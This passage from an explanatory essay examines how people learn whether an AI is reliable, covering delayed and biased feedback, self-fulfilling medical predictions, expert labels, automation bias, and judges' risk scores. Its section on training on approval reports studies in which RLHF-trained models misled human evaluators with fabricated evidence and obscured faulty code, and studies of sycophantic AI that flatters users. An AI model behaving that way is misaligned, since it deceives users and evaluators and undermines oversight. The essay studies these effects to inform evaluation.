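| 4 | 45 | 110 | 240 |
| 13 | 0 | 65 | 195 |
| 26 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| 156 (three years) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user also needs time to apply what they have learned. Suppose the accountant asks equal numbers of questions about wages and foreign income, and needs 29 checked answers of each type to tell which type the AI answers more accurately. At five questions a week, she will ask the 58 questions in about 12 weeks, and then she must wait for the last outcomes. If the model lasts 26 weeks and outcomes take four weeks to arrive, she will know after about 16 weeks and can use what she learned on about 52 more questions.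 If outcomes take 13 weeks, she will know after nearly 25 weeks and can use it on about seven.

A model life of 26 weeks may be too high an estimate for someone who always uses the newest version. A blog post, *Plotting AI model release cadence*, counted 13 major releases by Anthropic (one every 14 weeks), 11 by OpenAI (one every 17 weeks) and eight by Google (one every 23 weeks) between early 2023 and mid-2026.

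Google then began releasing models faster. In November 2026, it released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, described Google's release pace as still accelerating. A user who switched to each new model would have had about two weeks with it. A user making five decisions a week would see about five outcomes in time to apply them to the same model if outcomes took one week, and none if they took two.

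Few users need to switch that often. Neon was only slightly more capable than Gemini 4 Carbon, though about 17% cheaper per task. A company may also keep using an older model as long as the developer offers it. Releases are irregular, too. *Fortune's Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days (2026)* reported in September that Google's more powerful Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, had still not appeared. Users can therefore seldom predict how long a lesson about a model will remain useful.

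### Carrying lessons from one version to the next

The arithmetic assumes that a lesson becomes worthless when the model changes, which is too pessimistic. Versions of one system often have strengths and weaknesses in common, so a record of the old version is some guide to the new one. How good a guide it is depends on how much accuracy changes between versions. Let *p* be the old version's accuracy on some type of question, *n* the number of its answers that the user has checked, and *s* the typical change in accuracy from one version to the next. If accuracy is as likely to fall as to rise, the old record is worth about as much as

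*p*(1 − *p*) / [*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

checked answers from the new version.

Suppose the accountant has 110 checked answers about foreign income from the old version, which was right 60% of the time. If accuracy typically changes by two percentage points between versions, those answers are as informative as about 93 answers from the new version. If it changes by five points, they are as informative as about 51, and if it changes by ten points, about 20. With ten-point changes, even an unlimited record of the old version would be only as informative as 24 answers from the new one.

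She won't know the typical change until she has checked several versions. Some lessons may also last longer than others. If a new version improves on every type of question, her old accuracy figures will be too low, but the AI may still do worse on foreign income than on wages. The results for experienced managers are a reason for caution, because someone who knows the old version well may be slow to notice when the new one behaves differently.

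### Matching each outcome with its advice

Another reply is that delay does little harm if people can match each outcome with the advice that led to it. Poensgen (2019), summarizing earlier research, notes that delayed feedback did not affect performance in simple learning tasks where each response had one outcome. When the consequences of several choices overlap, even algorithms that follow Bayes's rule can need thousands of trials. The doctor whose laboratory result shows whether the bacteria were resistant to the usual antibiotic has an easier problem, because the result, though late, belongs to one patient and one recommendation.

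A decision log, which records the AI's advice, the version that gave it and what the user did, could put more users in the doctor's position. But Sterman's participants could look up their whole history before each decision and still performed badly, so a record does not help much unless it links each outcome to its cause. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* notes that outcome feedback had also failed to improve performance in earlier studies of dynamic tasks. In its own experiment with simulated software projects, people performed best when they received cognitive feedback, meaning information about how the parts of the task and their own judgments were related.

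A good log can't make an outcome arrive sooner, and an outcome that arrives after 26 weeks may be about a model the accountant no longer uses. But once an inspector has ruled on a return, the accountant knows the right answers to the questions behind it, and she can put those questions to a new version on the day it comes out. With 200 such questions, she could have 200 lessons about the new version that afternoon, even if the original rulings took three years.

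This works only if the law has not changed, the right answers did not depend on the AI's earlier advice, and the new version did not learn the rulings during training. The last condition is especially hard to meet for long-range political and business forecasts, because a model whose training data include an election result can name the winner without any skill at forecasting.

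## Outcomes that record the wrong answer

The accountant can use a file of old rulings to test a new version of her AI in an afternoon. But if the inspector once approved a faulty deduction, a version that repeats his mistake will score higher on that case than one that avoids it. She could therefore draw the wrong conclusion even with a prompt outcome for every answer. Outcomes can mislead people in this way when the AI's prediction has changed them, when they record somebody's opinion, or when they record only that the user was pleased.

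### Predictions that change what happens

Suppose an AI marks 100 hospital patients as beyond help, but 40 of them would live with continued treatment. The doctors withdraw treatment and all 100 die. The AI was wrong about 40 patients, but the record shows 100 correct predictions. By the earlier rule for a run without mistakes, the doctors would rule out an error rate above 3%, when the true rate was 40%. Like the typhoid physician, they made the wrong forecasts come true, and they can't tell from the files which 40 patients they could have saved.

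A useful warning can look like a false alarm for the same reason. Suppose another AI warns nurses that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 60 of them would do so if nobody intervened. The nurses act on every warning and prevent 40 of the 60 deteriorations. Only 20 patients get worse, so the AI seems to be right 20% of the time. If the nurses lose trust in it and ignore its warnings, 60 of every 100 patients it flags will deteriorate, and its recorded accuracy will rise to 60%.

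*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) identifies when a model can harm patients and still appear to predict well. In its main example, a medical centre wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of the side effects. It builds a model that forecasts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to treatment, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

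The usual check on such a model is the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that, of one randomly chosen patient who survived and one who died, the model gave the survivor the better forecast, counting ties as half. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If it treats everyone, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months, and the AUC is 0.60. If it treats only the first group, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second are alive. The AUC rises to 0.71 because growth rate now separates the survivors from the dead more sharply. Twenty more patients have died, but a centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

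The AUC can also rise when a model helps patients, depending on whom doctors treated before they used it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues set out the combinations for a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors had treated either everybody or nobody.

| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
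| Patients at high risk | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

A calibration check tests whether, for example, 40% of patients with a 40% survival forecast survive, but failing it doesn't show whether the model helped or harmed patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived, so the check would reveal that something had changed. But a model that saved lives would also fail. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if their treatment decisions stay the same, or change only where treatment has no effect, so a model that passes both times hasn't changed anyone's outcome.

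If patients do better or worse than forecast, the cause may be a change in other treatments rather than the use of the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which caregivers get the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Such a trial shows whether using the model helps patients, which matters more to a hospital than whether the model's forecasts come true.

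The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, though doctors do use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. In simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size, some models harmed patients while the AUC rose, occasionally by more than 0.1. The problem doesn't seem to require extreme assumptions, but simulations can't show how many of the models now in hospitals have it.

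### When the right answer is an opinion

*Position* recounts that the term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it has meant information measured at ground level instead of interpreted from a distance. But for a medical scan, the ground truth is often another doctor's interpretation of the same scan.

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, spent 11 months observing how managers in the radiology department of a large American hospital evaluated five AI tools. The tools had impressive published scores, including an AUC of 0.989 for one that estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. But all five disappointed the managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists, when they tried the tools on their own patients.

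The managers looked to the labels for an explanation. One asked of the standard they were using, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" For the brain tumour tool, the hospital had used one senior specialist's outlines. When the managers projected one of these on a screen, they found patchy areas in it and disagreed about how they would have drawn the tumour themselves. For bone age, they had no outside test to settle who was right. In the study behind one breast cancer tool, radiologists had read each mammogram without the patient's earlier images, which would be malpractice in ordinary care.

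The hospital's own trials can't show that the tools were bad, because those trials relied largely on the same kind of label. The managers still went ahead with three of the tools after considering the consequences of a mistake. For example, they accepted that the chest X-ray tool would wrongly mark some cases as urgent, because radiologists would still make every diagnosis.

Scoring an AI against such labels uses the agreement cue with an expert in place of the user, so it favours an AI that shares the expert's mistakes. If a radiologist labels each scan as showing a disease or not, and is right 85% of the time, an AI that gives the same answers, mistakes included, will score 100%. An AI that is right 95% of the time, with errors independent of the radiologist's, will score only 81.5%. A hospital that chose by score would buy the worse system. *TRIAGE* points out that label errors can be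 concentrated in one group of patients. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in that group, an AI that misses the same cases will appear accurate.

As AI systems improve, disagreements between their answers and the labels are more often due to errors in the labels. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but the researchers at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. They consulted the experts who had contributed those problems and found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and the model's answers were all correct.

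An AI that disagrees with an expert is therefore more likely to be right if it is very accurate. Suppose experts are right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and there are so many possible answers that two wrong ones never match. An AI that is right 60% of the time will disagree with the experts on 46% of problems and be right in 13% of those disagreements. An AI that is right 98% of the time will disagree on about 12% of problems and be right in 83% of those. Someone who learned with the first AI to side with the expert would be wrong in about five out of six disagreements between the second AI and an expert.

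Chandra and colleagues could settle the disputes over differing answers because an expert can recheck a calculation. If an AI and an expert make the same mistake, their answers match and nobody has a reason to recheck them. Most answers in this test were hard-to-guess numbers, so an accidental match on a wrong answer is unlikely. However, some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more plausible.

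### Labels from people who have seen the AI's answer

Organisations often ask people to review an AI's suggestions and then treat the reviewed answers as correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the AI's score. In the study, 410 online workers labelled quotations from community discussions by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines, and the majority view of five workers counted as the right answer. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and the rest saw none.

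The researchers scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The equivalent scores for Llama, a model from Meta, were 0.44 and 0.79. The two models scored only 0.62 against each other, so seeing a model's suggestions apparently made people's labels more like that model's. Workers with suggestions were no faster, but most groups felt more confident in their answers. The suggestions also changed the findings. Workers labelled 19 quotations as being about basing decisions on data when they had GPT-4's help, compared with four without it.

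Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of judgment, so some of the suggestions may have improved the labels. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a clearer case, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%, and the share for very experienced ones fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital that scored the AI against the radiologists' ratings would have missed many of the AI's errors.

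*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience protected people more. False AI findings made inexperienced readers much less likely to call a normal scan normal, but did not change how often very experienced readers did so. The study had only nine readers, so the result is tentative.

*Digital Registrar* found that starting from an AI's draft had almost no effect when pathologists extracted information from written cancer reports. Two pathologists labelled 893 reports with the draft and also labelled 196 of them without it. Kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance, differed by an average of 0.015 between the two conditions. The task may explain the contrast with mammography, since a pathologist can check a draft against the report's text, whereas someone rating a mammogram has only their own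 judgment to compare with the AI's.

The AI can even directly help decide which answer counts as right. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a test of AI for animal X-rays, objects that the researchers treated the majority opinion as the truth and counted the AI's answer as a vote. Fewer than six radiologists, on average, read each case, so the AI's vote could sometimes decide whether it was marked right.

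### Training on approval

Developers also use people's opinions to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. A second model, called a reward model, learns to imitate their judgments, and the developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Approval depends on how often the AI is right and on how convincing it is when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. Training could raise this to 70% either by making the AI right 75% of the time or by making its wrong answers persuasive enough that people approve 60% of them, and the reward would be the same.

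Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the second kind of change had happened in two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The programming model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, similar to those people wrote when they checked programs. Training barely changed how often either model was right.

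| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6 points | 41% and 65% | 43% and 59% |
| Stories, general user preferences | 9 points | 47% and 70% | 41% and 48% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14 points | 30% and 48% | 31% and 46% |

The trained models produced more believable fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness does not explain the result.

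In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three versions with the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval can reward misleading people.

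The original figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. But the two sets of results together suggest that approval is a much better training signal when whoever gives it can check the answer. Wen and colleagues had also found that models misled people far less after training that rewarded correctness directly.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Training on approval is one likely cause, because people often like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's. They also trusted the sycophantic AI's competence and integrity more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. If the accountant objects to a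 correct answer and the AI gives way, she may end up with a wrong deduction and a better opinion of the AI.

Users can rate an AI lower for avoiding flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an objective version of an AI with an ordinary one and two sycophantic ones. Users rated the objective version lower on respect than the others, though they talked with all four for about the same amount of time.

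But users do not reward unlimited flattery. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings were highest for neutral or supportive replies and lower for critical or sycophantic ones. Participants noticed when replies were excessively sycophantic, and in most conditions found them less warm. The findings are compatible if approval peaks at moderate agreement. Training on approval would then tend to produce an AI that is slightly too agreeable, which users would find harder to notice than gushing praise.

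People who notice that a chatbot is sycophantic may still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them.

Repeated use can also raise or lower people's trust in an AI when its accuracy hasn't changed. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants gave feedback to systems whose accuracy stayed constant. When the system located objects in photographs, participants thought it was getting worse, and those who corrected its mistakes in detail rated it as less accurate than those who only marked answers right or wrong. When the system identified the topic of a text, a task where the best choice of relevant words was partly a matter of opinion, participants thought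 it was getting better.

### Why more cases do not correct the error

Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases, but the outcomes make it look right in a share *s*. More cases bring the user's estimate closer to *s* and make the user more certain of it, but the gap between *s* and *a* remains, as when the accountant had checked only answers about wages. For the nurses who act on every warning, *a* is 60% and *s* is 20%, so they become more certain of an estimate that is 40 points too low.

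Even an unlimited number of such outcomes is worth only about

*a*(1 − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)²

accurate ones. For the nurses, this comes to 0.24 / 0.16 = 1.5. Two accurate outcomes from randomly chosen cases would typically bring them closer to the truth than any number of the outcomes they see. For the AI that copies a radiologist who is right 85% of the time, unlimited labels are worth about six accurate ones. A user who knew the size of the gap could subtract it, but would need accurate outcomes to measure it.

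Sycophancy adds a further problem because it makes the evidence depend on what the user already believes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they see. In the paper's game, players must work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule is that all three numbers are even, but a player might guess that they must also rise by two.

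Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20 and may repeat. Then 1,000 sequences of three even numbers are possible, and only eight of them rise by two. A player who considers both rules equally likely asks an AI for another example, and the AI picks one that fits her guess, such as 8-10-12. If she thinks it picked at random from the sequences that obey the rule, this example is 125 times as likely under her guess (one chance in eight) as under the true rule (one in 1,000). By Bayes's rule, she should now be more than 99% sure of her guess, which is wrong. If she knew that the AI would pick a sequence to fit her guess whatever the rule was, she would learn nothing from the example. A sequence picked at random from those that obey the true rule would break her guessed rule 99.2% of the time, and she would then see her mistake at once.

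Batista and Griffiths prove that if many such players talk to a sycophantic AI, the share who favour each rule stays the same on average. If 30% began with the right rule and 70% with a wrong one, the players will find their conversations informative and become more certain, but still only about 30% will favour the right rule.

The researchers tested the idea on 557 people, who saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences from a version of GPT-5.1. Among participants whose sequences came from a random list, regardless of their guesses, 29.5% found the rule. Only 8.4% found it when the AI chose sequences to confirm their guesses, and 5.9% when the AI had no special instructions, though the difference between these two results could be due to chance. Even when the AI chose sequences to contradict their guesses, only 14.1% found the rule, about half the rate for the random list. The uninstructed AI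 also raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be sycophantic.

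## Evidence from medicine, the courts and business strategy

Feedback at work is often bad in several ways at once. A doctor may learn what happened to only some patients, months later, from a record based on another doctor's opinion. For decades before AI systems became common, researchers studied how well professionals learn under such conditions, and their findings suggest what practice with an AI can and can't teach.

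### Weather forecasters and physicians

The US National Weather Service has included a probability of rain in its public forecasts since 1965. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she says 30%. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

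A forecast can be well calibrated but uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also needs discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the days when it rains. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found the Weather Service's rain forecasts relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination.

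Physicians' results vary much more from one judgment to another. *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (Dawson, 1995) reviews studies of how well physicians estimate the chance of common diagnoses and outcomes. The table gives the results and how a doctor would ordinarily learn the answer. Its measure of discrimination is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

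| Judgment | How the doctor could learn the answer | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, in emergency patients with chest pain | Hospital tests, usually within a day or so | 0.87 | Generally good, but too high for estimates between 30% and 70% |
| Death in hospital, in intensive care patients | The patient dies or leaves | 0.83–0.90 | Varied |
| Survival for two and six months, in seriously ill patients | News of the patient after discharge | 0.78 | Expected too many deaths |
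| Pneumonia, in outpatients | A chest X-ray, if the doctor orders one | 0.73 | When doctors said 90%, 20% of patients had it |
| Streptococcal sore throat, in adults | A throat swab, if the doctor takes one | 0.67 | Average estimate 62%, when 8% had it |

The two pneumonia figures come from different studies. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009, a reprint of their 1981 study) found that doctors overestimated the chance of pneumonia but were sensitive to which symptoms predicted it better. The doctors also appeared to use base rates (how common the illness was) correctly, so ignorance of its rarity does not seem to explain the overestimates.

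Poor feedback is one likely reason. Dawson points out that ethics, cost and convenience often stop doctors from ordering the definitive test, so they do not find out when they were wrong. If a patient takes antibiotics for a cough and recovers, the recovery will seem to confirm the diagnosis, even if the cough would have cleared up anyway.

Doctors may also raise their estimates for an illness they would regret missing. But missing a heart attack is at least as serious as missing pneumonia, and their estimates for heart attacks were much better. Random error is another partial explanation. If a doctor's estimates vary by chance, the cases she puts at 90% will include many where chance pushed her estimate up. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, note that such error can account for much of the poor calibration found in research, though not all of it.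 It can hardly explain the sore throat estimates, because random errors largely cancel out in an average, and the average estimate was nearly eight times the true rate.

### Feedback or predictability?

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau compared occupations in which researchers had found real expertise with those in which experienced people performed poorly. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists.

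| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

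Shanteau thought several features distinguished the first group, including good feedback, predictable outcomes and material that stays the same while the expert examines it. We can't tell from the lists which of these mattered most. A stockbroker, for example, gets excellent feedback on a share price that hardly anyone can predict. An admissions officer might be able to predict which students will do well, but never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

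Philip Tetlock's study of political experts is ambiguous in the same way. He collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts, and their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to an unpredictable environment. They doubt that anyone could know what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But someone who forecasts ten years ahead also gets very little feedback in a career, so the experts might have done badly even if the events had been predictable.

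Meteorologists have a way to separate the two problems. They score a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Let *p* be the stated probability, *f* how often the event happened when the forecaster stated *p*, and *r* how often it happened overall. Then

average squared error = average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

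The first term is the error from poor calibration, and a forecaster can reduce it to zero in any environment by always stating the overall rate. The middle term measures discrimination, which is low if the available cues predict little. The last term depends only on how common the event is.

Suppose a doctor tells every adult with a sore throat that the chance of a streptococcal infection is 62%, when 8% have one. The average squared error is 0.2916 − 0 + 0.0736, or about 0.37. A doctor who always said 8% would score 0.07, even without being able to tell which patients were more likely to be infected. Low predictability therefore doesn't justify estimates this far off. The first doctor could have matched the lower score just by knowing how often such patients have the infection, which complete outcome data would have shown.

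Hard tasks seem to make people's calibration worse. A 1981 research review, excerpted in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), found that untrained people were more overconfident on harder tasks. When people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20% to 50% of the time. Some weather forecasters avoided overconfidence, but the reviewers could not tell whether this was because of their training, experience, special instructions or the quantities they forecast, such as the next day's high temperature.

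Two card games provide a closer comparison, because the outcomes in both are prompt and accurate. Wright and colleagues report that research found very good calibration among bridge players. Blackjack dealers saw thousands of hands every working week, but they judged how often certain hands occur no better than other people. The researchers who studied them suggested that the dealers had no motive to pay attention. A bridge player needs to estimate what the other players hold, while a dealer follows the house rules whatever the odds. Someone who has to process an AI's output without deciding whether to trust it may learn as little from the results as the dealers did.

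### The mistakes a radiologist can see

Radiologists who use AI get plenty of practice. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI on chest X-rays for four years. The radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day. At 250 working days a year, that would be about 31,000 in four years.

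The radiologists said this experience had taught them where the AI tends to go wrong, and that they rechecked those findings more carefully. Their examples included nipple shadows, bone artefacts and heart monitor leads that the AI mistook for disease. A trained reader can recognise such a mistake by looking at the image again, so the radiologists could learn about these false alarms without hearing what happened to the patient.

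The radiologists also called feedback a "must-have", by which they meant a quick way to tell developers about the AI's errors. Such reports could improve the system, but they would not tell the radiologists about errors they had missed themselves. One said she was finished with a case once the AI had flagged the area that already concerned her. If she and the AI both overlook something, neither will report it.

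Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is well. They argue that this trust leaves no trace in hospital records. If an AI wrongly marks a healthy patient as ill, its output is on file. If it fails to flag a tumour and the radiologist then misses it too, the hospital records the miss as the radiologist's error. Even a hospital that investigates every missed diagnosis could therefore fail to count the AI's part.

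The proposal is untested, and relying on an AI when it flags nothing is often reasonable. Suppose 2% of patients have a lung nodule, and the AI flags 95% of the nodules and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. Among patients it does not flag, only about one in 930 has a nodule. But the AI may be much worse at finding some kinds of nodule. If 10% of patients in a group have a nodule of a kind that the AI flags only 50% of the time, and its false-alarm rate is still 5%, about one unflagged patient in 18 has a nodule. The radiologist sees the same blank result in both cases, so it does not show which patients are at higher risk.

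### When trust falls without feedback

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied how radiographers respond to a poor AI. The system had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, all X-rays of arms and hands. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers saw three examinations each. They gave their own opinion, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis and confidence, but they were not told the right answers.

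| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before and after, on a scale of 0 to 5 | 4.1 and 3.4 | 3.9 and 3.2 |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

Rainey and colleagues suggest that trust may have fallen because participants noticed the AI's mistakes. But the participants' first answers were right only 52% of the time, perhaps because many were looking at X-rays on a phone. At that level, they could learn almost nothing about an AI's accuracy from whether it agreed with them. By the earlier formula for two possible answers, they would agree with an AI that was right 57% of the time on about 50% of cases, and with one that was right 95% of the time on about 52%, so a much better AI might have seemed wrong to them nearly as often.

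The heatmaps could have revealed the AI's mistakes by highlighting the wrong part of an image. But the study had no comparison group with an accurate AI, and only 78 of the 94 participants gave a final rating. Each participant also saw only three examinations. If the software drew them at random from the 21, about one participant in six saw no AI errors. Trust fell, as was appropriate for a poor AI, but this is weak evidence that people can detect a poor AI unaided.

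Even this AI raised overall accuracy from 52% to 61%. The participants trusted it less by the end, but its wrong answers still lowered their accuracy, especially among the students.

### A benefit too small for one reader to notice

A radiologist who recalls a woman after a mammogram can usually find out within weeks whether she has cancer. If the radiologist clears her, a missed cancer may go unnoticed until she develops symptoms or attends her next screening, perhaps two years later and at another clinic. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are called interval cancers.

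Interval cancers are especially useful for evaluating an AI. A system could find more cancers at screening by flagging tumours that would never have caused harm. That would make it look better without helping anyone, but it would not reduce the number of interval cancers.

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI. They raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, even with this many women.

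No single radiologist could learn from practice whether AI reduces interval cancers. Suppose 1.8 women in 1,000 develop an interval cancer without AI, and 12% fewer do with it. By the earlier formula for comparing two accuracies, the radiologist would need to follow about 570,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 10,000 mammograms a year, that would take 57 years with the AI and another 57 without it.

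A radiologist may still become good at recognising the AI's typical false alarms, but it takes a trial to show whether the AI reduces missed cancers. If a radiologist sees 16 interval cancers in a year with AI and 18 in a year without it, the difference could be due to chance.

Few studies have followed clinicians long enough to show what they learn in ordinary work. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Two took place in real clinical settings, and the rest were surveys or simulations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) included 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust, mostly by asking people how much they trusted the system. Relatively few linked the results to patients' outcomes or to whether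 the trust was justified.

Clinical experience had no consistent effect on how much people gained from AI. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more. A radiologist who has read X-rays for years can still learn about the AI only by reading cases with it.

Jackson and colleagues also cite hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their first opinion, and patients did no better as a result. A doctor who follows an AI only when it agrees with her makes the same decisions she would have made alone. If she never learns what happened to the patients for whom she rejected its advice, she also misses the evidence that could have changed her mind.

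### How judges use risk scores

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or fail to return to court. Judges can override the score, and they have long experience of such decisions. But when they jail a defendant before trial, they never learn whether that person would have committed another crime or missed court if released.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

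This decline doesn't show that judges had learned the scores were unreliable. They may have returned to old habits, as Stevenson found judges did in Kentucky after the state required them to consider risk scores before setting bail. Judges in Virginia also had a reason to reject scores they thought were accurate. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the system gave them high scores, but judges tended to be lenient with them because courts have long considered the young less to blame.

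A judge's decision to override an algorithm is easier to evaluate when the only question is what the defendant will do. In their 2023 paper *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events.

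The researchers could measure this despite the missing outcomes because the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants, and the algorithm recommends releasing 800 of them. The lenient judge releases all 800. The strict judge overrides 200 of the recommendations and releases the other 600, of whom 60, or 10%, fail to return to court.

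If 120 of the lenient judge's 800 fail to return, the extra 200 people account for about 60 of the failures, a rate of 30%, so the strict judge was good at choosing whom to hold. If only 80 of the 800 fail to return, the extra 200 failed at the same 10% rate as everyone else, and the strict judge's overrides were no better than random. The strict judge's own record is the same in both cases, with 60 failures among 600 releases, so detecting the mistake requires the lenient judge's records.

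Experience had evidently not taught most of these judges when to reject the algorithm's advice. But the successful 10% show that some people can improve on an algorithm, so forbidding overrides would also prevent these improvements. Judges in either group could hardly tell from their own cases which group they were in.

### Checking a citation and judging a strategy

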